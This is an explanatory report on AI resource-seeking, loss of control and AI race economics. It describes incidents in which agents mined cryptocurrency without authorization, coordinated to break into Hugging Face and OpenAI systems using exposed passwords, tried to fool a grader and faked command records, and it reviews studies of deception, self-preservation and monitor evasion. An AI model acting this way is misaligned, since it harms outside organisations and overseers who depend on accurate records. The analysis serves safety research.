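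Property law may be enough to protect resources from theft by an AI system that people can find and stop, but it does not prevent owners from selling to the highest bidder. Courts do not generally recognise AI systems as owners, so anything a system acquires belongs in law to a person or a company, and the police can help recover stolen goods. When an owner sells freely, however, property law protects the buyer's right to keep what was sold.

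If most households owned shares in the firms that used AI, the profits would give those households money to bid for resources. People who live on wages and own very little would have no such income if their work lost its value, unless governments taxed the firms and shared out the proceeds.

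## What tests and incidents have shown

### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

The reported incident that most resembles an AI system taking resources for itself involves ROME, an agent from a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), is mainly about software for training agents and devotes only a few paragraphs to the incident. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* gives the model's size as 30 billion parameters, or weights.

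Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses large amounts of computation to earn digital coins. The team first suspected an intruder or a mistake in its network settings, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently occurred while an agent was running code. In the model's logs, the team found that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic. It had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted graphics chips from training to mining. According to the team, the agent had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

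The two sets of records match, which is fairly good evidence that the activity came from an agent. But the team doesn't say how long the mining lasted, how many chips it used, how much it earned or who would have received the coins, and it quotes none of the agent's reasoning. The team calls the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning, which leaves it unclear whether the agent was mining as a means to something else, as "instrumental" in Bostrom's sense implies, or for no purpose, as "side effects" implies.

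Other writers have suggested motives that don't appear in the technical report. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes mining as a way to reach a high score, while the forum post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* claims that the agent decided money would help it finish its task. The explanation about scores is hard to believe, because mining coins doesn't make a program pass its tests. Training might fail to remove a habit of mining that didn't harm the score, but that wouldn't explain how the habit began. Live Science also suggests that the model may have learned the behaviour from training data that included examples of automated mining, which would explain it without any plan to become rich.

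People in the forum discussion objected to the word "confirmed" and suggested that an employee might have used the agent to mine, or that an outsider might have planted instructions for it to find. The agent also may not have been ROME. The team describes the incident in a section on preparing training data, so an existing model could have been responsible while producing examples for ROME to learn from. But the same section also refers to reinforcement learning, which suggests the agent was ROME. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered its questions. Nobody has produced evidence for an intruder or a dishonest employee, but the published account isn't detailed enough to rule them out.

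The team responded by tightening its restrictions and writing new training examples with built-in temptations. In one, an agent can finish an ordinary programming job quickly by changing a protected system file. The team then trained the model on examples of agents that avoided such temptations.

### How the Hugging Face attack happened

Outsiders know much more about the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI let independent researchers read what its agents wrote while they worked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The transcripts include the agents' chains of thought, which are the basis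 for claims about what the agents believed or wanted.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage. Each agent was supposed to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

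The agents communicated through a shared service for installing software, where one of them had left a note asking for help. Roughly 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board, but of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part.

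Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But after reading a published paper about the test, they believed that the grader would also check *how* they had obtained each flag. They hoped to learn how the grader worked from records of other test runs on Hugging Face, so that they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues conclude that this was a stronger motive than stealing answers. In fact, OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check the method, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

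On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. A day later the agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. According to OpenAI, they reached dozens of servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and access to the company's messaging system. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. Agents then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster before a security alert exposed them on 19 July. An internal OpenAI team had seen agents using an earlier message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand its importance.

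### What the agents knew, and why they did it

Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and because they tended to help their peers. One agent stopped because it thought it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission and continued. The transcripts don't support Fortune's (2026) report in July that the models may not have regarded their work as cheating and were not knowingly hacking. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and he may still be right that the agents didn't set out to cause damage.

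Some agents refused to take part, and some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. The models' grasp of ethics therefore made some difference, which partly supports Thorstad's appeal to moral understanding. But most of the agents that had spent time on the board still joined the attack.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. In one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly probed systems beyond their tasks, and training reinforced this. Unauthorised communication also became more common in a training run, and OpenAI thinks it spread from exercises that allowed agents to work as a team.

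A competing explanation puts more of the blame on OpenAI's precautions, and much of what the company has published supports Misra's complaint about lax security. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. In a test it built afterwards, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

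Both explanations could be true, since training may have led the agents to attempt the attack and missing safeguards may have let them get so far. A hundredfold drop would also suggest that the behaviour depended heavily on the agents' circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed drive to acquire access. But the measurement is OpenAI's own, from tests that resembled the one that had gone wrong.

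The standard argument for resource-seeking fits some of what happened. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began to collect access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group. The argument fits less well with the agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances, or with those that pressed agents that were short of time to do the same. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to volunteer. One that was generally inclined to help its peers, or that had absorbed the language and habits of a team, might have volunteered.

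Agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in doing this, and that agents had faked commands or results in about 7% of the transcripts. All the fakes they noticed were small tests, and whenever the agents explained themselves, they were trying to fool the automatic grader rather than people. This is less worrying than an attempt to deceive OpenAI's staff, but engineers rely on the same records to find out what an agent has done.

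The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, do much of the reading. They could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI agreed the questions with them and had the right to remove non-public information. It gave them free use of its models but did not pay them. The investigators report that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The agreement did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which were two of the most useful questions. A commenter on the forum copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised the terms and suggested that the law should require outside investigations of serious incidents. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity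 in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the attack "a major warning shot".

Other incidents make it harder to dismiss the attack as one company's mistake. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations, and the agent that invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer was being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute. However, all of these cases come from cybersecurity tests, where the assignment is often to break into something, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would do anything similar while booking travel or preparing accounts.

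### Whether more training makes it worse

OpenAI saw rule-breaking increase during training, but a study of a much smaller model found that it rose and then fell. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers release copies from different stages of training. The last stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers, for example to mathematical problems.

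Each version answered the same 76 questions from a test called InstrumentalEval. The questions fall into six groups: evading shutdown, hacking computers, running copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. Another AI model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for the kind of reasoning that instrumental convergence predicts. A score of at least 0.5 counted as positive.

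| Stage of training | Positive answers out of 76 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After training on preferred answers | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

More than half of the increase came before reinforcement learning began, while the model was learning which of two answers people prefer. The rate rose from 34.2% at step 175 to a peak of 46.1%, then fell to 38.2% by step 275, so the height of the peak may be partly chance. The decline is better established, because the rate dropped at every checkpoint after step 200. Compared with the earliest version, the final version gained positive answers on three questions and lost them on 13. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same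 family, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though that result is preliminary.

The scores depend heavily on the judge. A second AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 68.75% of answers on average, but on only 55% at the peak. Two judges that each marked 46% of answers as positive at random would agree about half the time (0.46² + 0.54² ≈ 0.50). Agreement reached 88% for the final version, but almost every answer there was negative, and with a positive rate of 11.8%, chance alone would produce 79% agreement. The result is therefore much stronger evidence of a decline than of any particular rate.

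Alparslan and colleagues cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, which could also have affected the trend. If later versions reasoned at more length, the cutoff might have removed more of the passages that would have earned a positive score.

Even a perfectly reliable score would measure what a model writes, not its goals. A model can describe how a machine might avoid shutdown because its training data includes many stories in which machines do so. A model could also behave badly with real tools after giving harmless answers to questions about hypothetical ones. Alparslan and colleagues accept that a positive answer doesn't show that the model has a corresponding internal goal or that the behaviour would continue in another setting. None of their six groups of questions is specifically about acquiring resources, although hacking and self-copying are closely related.

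This result may differ from OpenAI's because the training rewarded different things. OpenAI's agents had tools and sometimes earned more reward by probing places they were not supposed to enter. A model rewarded for getting sums right gains nothing from writing about escape. If that is the explanation, reinforcement learning does not generally tend to produce convergent behaviour, but it can strengthen such behaviour wherever it earns reward.

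### Attempts to weigh the evidence as a whole

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that loss of control might involve, and found the experimental evidence suggestive but weak. The paper counts control as lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, which is a weaker definition than "no clear path to regaining control". Three reviewers judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and would apply outside the laboratory.

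| Property | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception, reward hacking, agency, misgeneralised goals, persuasion, self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative, because two studies point in opposite directions |
| Situational awareness, including a model's knowledge of itself | Weakly implausible |

Their overall verdict, "weakly plausible", means that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws. It is not a probability. They found the most evidence for strategic deception, but it is unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or repeating a pattern suggested by an artificial prompt. No study scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. Better evidence on the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to collect responsibly, since nobody should release a self-copying system to see whether it spreads.

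Several mediocre studies could earn a false claim the label "weakly plausible" as easily as a true one. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and their lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development. But those biases would probably make the evidence look stronger, so they don't explain the cautious verdict.

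The review covers systems available up to mid-2025 and leaves out gradual delegation. The Hugging Face attack provides some of the evidence missing from the review's 19 studies, because the servers and victims were real. It is much weaker as an experiment because nobody ran the same agents under controlled variations at the time, which makes it hard to tell which of OpenAI's four patterns mattered most.

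Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, try to predict failures. They use 29 sets of tasks to score a model on misaligned motive, ability to cause harm and success at evading monitoring, then multiply the three scores. A low score on one factor can therefore offset high scores on the others. On an illustrative scale from 0 to 1, a model with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 gets 0.064, while a model with 0.5 on all three gets 0.125.

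They compared these scores with the behaviour of 13 models in 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure if the model completed a harmful objective and a monitoring model didn't notice. Across the models, the correlation between predicted risk and the average failure rate was 0.84. For individual models in individual scenarios, it was 0.57, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation. Ability alone did not explain the differences, since GPT-5.2 failed less often than the similarly capable Gemini 3 Pro.

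This is useful for comparing models, but the 0.84 is less impressive than it looks. With 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and the models aren't fully independent because five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Huang and colleagues also built each scenario by combining one motive, one ability and one form of evasion from the list they had used for the scores, so they largely showed that short tests predict longer tests of the same things. Nobody can check whether either kind of test predicts a real loss of control until one happens.

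The International AI Safety Report judged that systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but its evidence dates from before December 2025. The July attack makes that judgement look dated but doesn't overturn it. The agents coordinated for days without permission and entered several organisations' systems, but Hugging Face could still cut them off and OpenAI could still end their runs. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) treats behaviour that undermines control as an early warning of losing it, and as already a serious practical problem for safety testing.

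### Breaking limits, using resources and wanting them

An agent can exceed the limits of its task without taking anything of value. It can also use someone else's resources without any lasting interest in acquiring them. The evidence is much stronger for some of these behaviours than for others.

| Behaviour | Best evidence | Has anyone observed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding a task's limits | The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three breaches | Yes, repeatedly |
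| Using resources without permission | The Hugging Face attack; ROME's mining, if the team's account is right | Yes |
| Seeking resources as a standing aim | Some agents in the July attack collected access for the group | No |

The July incident provides evidence of unauthorised resource use that doesn't depend on ROME. Agents took over a machine that a stranger was renting from the cloud company Modal and used it to reach the internet more easily. They also used other people's passwords and ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. The agents took little compared with what people depend on, and no reported case involves an AI system depriving the public of electricity, money or communications.

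A standing aim would carry over from one task to the next and lead a system to gather more than its current task could use. Such an aim could explain why ROME's mining recurred across several runs, but so could a bad habit learned from data. The agents at Hugging Face wanted access mainly because they expected it to reveal how the grader worked. Their interest in the company dropped sharply on 12 July, when they had found nothing useful about the grader. This suggests the access was a means to an end, although many of their runs also stopped at about the same time.

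The lack of evidence for a standing aim is only partly reassuring. Russell's coffee robot doesn't need one, since any long or difficult enough task could give it a new reason to acquire resources. The agents in these cases also worked for days at most, which is too short to reveal plans that need months. Developers could test for a standing aim more directly by leaving an agent running in a sealed environment after it finishes its task, with more money and computing power within reach, and seeing whether it takes them.

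## Why competition can reward less caution

Two mechanisms can give an AI company reason to take more risk than the public would want. One is *external cost*, harm that falls on people other than those who profit from the activity. The other is a race, in which each developer gains by being first and so has reason to spend less time or money on safety. Either can exist without the other, though critics of the industry often treat them as a single complaint. A monopolist can harm other people through its accidents without bearing the cost, and competitors can skimp on safety even if each would have to pay for all the damage it did.

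### Harm that other people pay for

In an example with invented figures, a firm worth $1 trillion can earn $10 billion by releasing a model early, but doing so adds a 0.1% chance of $100 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, so society as a whole expects to lose $90 billion. The firm, however, can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion. It therefore expects to gain $9 billion, which gives it an incentive to release early even if it has no rivals.

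A party is *judgment-proof* if it could not pay the damages a court might award. Shavell (2005) shows that such people engage too often in risky activities and take too little care. His model is about individuals, although he expects many of its conclusions to hold for firms. Frontier developers are judgment-proof for the largest disasters. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Anthropic's cash at its listing, about $230 billion, would cover less than 2% of that. Its shares were worth about $2 trillion, but a company that had just caused such a disaster could hardly sell new ones.

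The example leaves out the customers. If they gained more than $90 billion from the early release, society would benefit overall despite the risk. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when a single developer's interests match society's. If D is the total harm and C is what customers gain for each dollar of profit, the firm should be liable for D/(1 + C). If customers gain $4 for each dollar of profit, the firm should pay for a fifth of the harm. A firm that had to pay for all of it would be too cautious, since it would collect only a fifth of the benefit. A firm that doesn't bear all the harm it causes therefore isn't necessarily reckless. But the firm in the example bears only a hundredth of the harm, so its incentives would match society's only if customers gained $99 for each dollar of profit.

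Executives would also suffer in a global catastrophe, which gives them a reason for caution that doesn't appear in the firm's accounts. But they would bear only a tiny part of the harm, and the reason weakens if they think a rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that a disaster that would ruin every competitor doesn't affect each one's decision about whether to move first. This holds only to the extent that one developer's restraint would leave the danger unchanged.

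### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how a race can reduce safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds AI first. That team's project then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the other teams' safety levels.

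A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's *enmity*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that everyone chooses the same safety level s. Each team then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

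- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/µ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and those victories are now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/n.

Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller

When µ and e both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a race between two teams and 0.2 in a race between five, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

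A direct check with two teams gives the same answer. At an enmity of 1, a team cares only about winning safely. When both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, each has a 50% chance of winning and half of its victories are safe, so it wins safely 25% of the time. If one team cuts its safety to 0.4, it wins 59.5% of the time but wins safely only 23.8% of the time. If it raises its safety to 0.6, it wins safely 24.3% of the time, so neither change helps. If both teams chose complete safety, each would win safely 50% of the time. They can't reach that outcome by choosing separately, because each team could then win safely even more often by cutting its own safety a little.

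When two teams compete in the model, halving enmity to 0.5 raises the chosen safety level to 1 and removes the risk. The model assumes that any team willing to accept the delay can achieve complete safety, so it overstates how much a real change of attitude would help, though the direction of the effect is more believable.

A company's enmity is the share of the value of winning that it would lose by coming second. If losing would leave it with 60% of what it would have earned by winning, its enmity is 0.4. If losing would bankrupt it, its enmity is close to 1. In that case, a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion would cost its shareholders no more than losing to a competitor. Because other people would bear the rest of the cost, the company has less reason to be careful, which makes the race more dangerous.

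### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams take more risks when they know more about their own and others' capabilities. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with µ = 1:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

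A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, because it would rarely win otherwise. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would make winning worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the share of the value the second team loses when its rival wins. The second team therefore gives up as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader cannot be safer than that without being overtaken, and the limit falls as its lead narrows.

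Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. If teams know only their own capabilities and µ is large, the winner is seldom a weak team with a reason to take risks, and adding more teams makes this even rarer. At a µ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

In this model, each team chooses once and can't react to what its rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed, and disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of it. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate a. If both keep level with safety research, profits grow at the slower rate ga, without risk. When racing carries a constant yearly risk h, both firms do better by holding back if

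h > (1 − g)a

Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year in a race and safety research advances at 40% of top speed. Holding back then lowers the firms' profit growth by 12 percentage points a year, so it benefits them only if the yearly risk of disaster from racing is above 12%. If that risk were 10%, which most people would find appalling, both firms would still expect to earn more by racing. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of disaster, and they note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms cared about wider losses.

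In their model, firms race when the risk is low and do not race when it is high. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly finds that self-interest can lead rival countries to favour a moratorium.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a longer lead before its rival can respond. This qualifies the 2013 result. Information is dangerous when it only shows a team how close its rivals are, but it helps when firms can use it to check that others are holding back and respond if they aren't.

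### How the two mechanisms combine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) combines both mechanisms in one model. Three labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI automates programming for AI research to when it outperforms the best human experts at everything. Faster research improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out all three labs. Each lab counts only a third of the risk it adds, because the rest falls on the other two.

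| | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts all the risk it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing only the prize closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule, or 91% of the gap. But if labs first take full account of the risk they add, removing the prize closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the mechanisms multiply each other's effects. A lab that counts only a third of the risk gives every advantage of speed three times as much weight as it otherwise would.

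These figures are illustrations of how the mechanisms interact, not estimates of what will happen. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The labs in his model also place no value on revenue from customers during the period, so the slowest rows in the table describe companies unlike any that exist.

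The common rule is also less cautious than it may appear. It sets the pace that would be best for the three labs if they decided together, and that pace still carries a 6% chance of catastrophe. It takes into account the harm the labs would do to one another, but not losses to anyone else.

In the same model, the risk rises with the number of labs, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms in their model race even though each expects success to leave it worse off. These results count against the idea that breaking up large AI companies would make AI safer, but they don't cover the other dangers of a monopoly.

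### Whether coming first brings a prize

Developers have reason to race only if they gain something by being first. If customers could switch freely and rivals caught up within weeks, a developer would lose little by waiting for another round of tests. A simplified case of Choi and colleagues' two-firm model, with invented figures, shows how much the incentive to rush depends on the advantage of being first.

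Two firms have the same technology, which has a 50% chance of being unsafe. In each of two periods, a safe product earns $10 billion in total, while releasing an unsafe one costs $12 billion in liability. A firm that waits one period can test the technology and learn for certain whether it is safe. Firms that release together share profits and liability equally. A firm that releases first keeps most of the market if the product proves safe, and withdraws it otherwise.

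| Share the first firm keeps | Both wait | Both release now | Only one releases now | Its rival, which waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.5 billion each | $2 billion each | $3.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 55% | $2.5 billion each | $2 billion each | $1.75 billion | $2.25 billion |

If the first firm to release keeps 90% of the market, each firm does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. Both therefore release an untested product and earn less than if both had waited. If the first firm keeps only 55%, each does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so neither rushes. Choi and colleagues also describe the opposite problem. When tests are poor and a competitor's release would reveal a lot about safety, each firm may wait for the other to experiment, and a useful product may arrive too late.

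Nobody knows which row better describes the AI industry. Choi and colleagues list several sources of a lasting lead. Users' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, and an agent that has learned a customer's habits is hard to replace. A developer with a better internal model can also use it to build the next one. METR's finding that AI has sped up Anthropic's research somewhat supports this last idea, although rivals have capable models too.

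An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that the race has no finish line because AI knowledge leaks, competitors quickly copy and reverse-engineer it, and AI products have few of the network effects that keep users on a dominant social network. Even in Gan's model, where competition causes most of the danger, a lead of a few months adds little to a lab's chance of winning. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. By the same formula, a three-month lead raises its chance only to about 38.5%.

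But fast imitation also takes away time a careful leader could spend on safety. In the 2013 model, when capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/e. Imitation lowers e by making second place more valuable, and it lowers Δ by bringing the second team closer. If both fall by half, the leader's safety level stays the same.

A developer may also fear falling behind more than it hopes for lasting dominance. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. They often chose unsafe development even when the risk to themselves was highest, and those who were behind chose it more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this type in which safe work moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe work by 1.5, but only the company that chose unsafe work risks a setback.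 Passing the risk on to others therefore can't explain the players' behaviour. However, the players had far less at stake than a real company, and no engineers, board or regulator to restrain them.

### Whether safety work slows a developer down

All of these race models assume that safety work slows developers down, which is true of only some of it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the progress that a developer gives up for safety testing an "alignment tax". Computing power that runs tests can't also train the next model, and a developer that restricts what its agents may do will disappoint some customers. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company may lose market share to a less careful one if it delays a release for more testing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that those willing to abandon safety altogether may reach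 superintelligence first.

A commenter in a forum discussion of the 2013 model, *ai arms race*, objected that teams need to be safe in at least some respects to be effective in the real world. The history of chatbots supports this, because the post-training that makes a base model usable is both alignment work and product development. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred answers from a model trained to follow instructions over those from a base model with more than 100 times as many weights.

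The 2013 model can be adjusted to account for this objection. Suppose safety work doesn't set a team back up to a level of 0.7, because it improves the product as much as it delays it, and slows the team down only beyond that level. With two teams and an enmity of 1, both then choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and the risk falls from 50% to 30%. Teams still have an incentive to cut safety down to 0.7, but they gain no speed by cutting it further.

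Safety work that customers notice therefore needs little outside encouragement. Companies have less commercial reason to take precautions that protect other people, such as testing whether a model would help someone make a virus, or monitoring agents that work only inside the company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that lacked ChatGPT's safeguards. One incident doesn't establish a pattern, but commercial incentives give reason to expect weaker protection in systems that customers don't use.

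Better safety techniques help less than they might, because competitors can use the extra safety to go faster. In Gan's model, if safety research produces 25% more knowledge, the risk at the original speed drops from 75% to 63%, but the labs then speed up and the risk rises to 66%. If every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs raise their research spending as far as the remaining computing power allows, and the risk falls only to 53.6%.

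Companies may also invest too little in discovering such techniques. Weil (2024) explains in *The limits of liability* that safety research is a public good, because one lab's use of an idea doesn't prevent another from using it, and it is hard to exploit an idea without revealing it. A firm that pays for a breakthrough may therefore give its competitors the same benefit for free. This problem would remain even if every firm paid in full for the harm it caused.

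### Who can make caution pay

Customers have the most direct influence. A business that loses its database to a careless AI agent can buy from someone else, and news of the loss may lead others to do the same. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) shows that firms may limit their use of capable AI for fear of security breaches, but that they use more of it than is best for society when outsiders bear part of the losses. For example, a hospital may insist on an accurate assistant without asking whether the same model could help someone attack a power station.

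Insurers can reward caution with lower premiums when losses are frequent enough to measure and small enough to cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) estimates that private insurers could cover AI catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. According to the paper, larger ones, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, are almost uninsurable, and insurers will also struggle to price criminal misuse.

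Firms that can't pay for all the harm they might cause have little reason to buy full liability insurance. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) illustrates this with someone who might cause $100,000 of harm but could pay only $30,000. If this person insured fully, 70% of the premium would cover the $70,000 they would never have paid. Insurance may even make customers less careful if insurers can't observe how much care they take.

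Lawsuits work best when a victim can trace a serious loss to one company that can afford to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asks whether frontier developers could pay about $20 billion in damages, which it considers roughly the most insurers could cover. Anthropic could now pay that from cash, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to prevent accidents of that size. Weil, who wants liability to be the centre of AI regulation, accepts that it won't address some harms. Misinformation spread by AI is unlikely to lead to a successful claim, and courts could not sensibly hold a lab responsible for making competitors hurry by publishing its research.

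Companies can suffer reputational damage for harming outsiders as well as customers, provided people learn of the harm and know whom to blame. Boeing hurried to develop the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model, and two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft, airlines cancelled orders, and the company lost more than $20 billion. Competition had made the shortcut attractive, but it left even Boeing worse off. But investigators could examine the wreckage, and Boeing could repair the design.

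The evidence on AI is less encouraging. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into three organisations, and four months later it raised a record sum from investors at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Those investors may have forgiven the breaches because the damage was small or the company had disclosed them.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Customers, insurers, courts and the public mostly respond to harm after it has happened. Their responses can correct a company's behaviour when everyone can recover from the harm and the company still exists. If an AI system permanently disempowered humanity, nobody would be able to sue, cancel a contract or raise a premium. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible.

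A reckless developer may look as safe as a careful one until such a catastrophe happens. Suppose the reckless developer makes 50 releases, each with a 0.1% chance of irreversible disaster. The chance that none of them causes a disaster is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. The developer will very probably have an excellent record and more money than a competitor that spent months on extra precautions, so customers and investors who judge by results will prefer it. If accidents were less severe, they would see enough failures to learn which developer takes more risks.

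Smaller accidents sometimes reveal a larger danger early enough to act on it. Weil thinks courts could use these near misses to make developers pay in advance for risks that nobody could insure, but he acknowledges that this fails if disaster comes without warning.

A firm has some reason of its own to fear mistakes it can't reverse. In Choi and colleagues' two-period model of a single developer, releasing a product early reveals whether it is safe, and the developer can withdraw it if it isn't. Suppose an accident would cost the firm nine times what a safe product earns in one period, and the firm cares equally about both periods. If we leave out the option to wait and test, the firm would release the product if the chance of harm was below about 18%. If it couldn't withdraw the product, it would release it only if the chance was below 10%.

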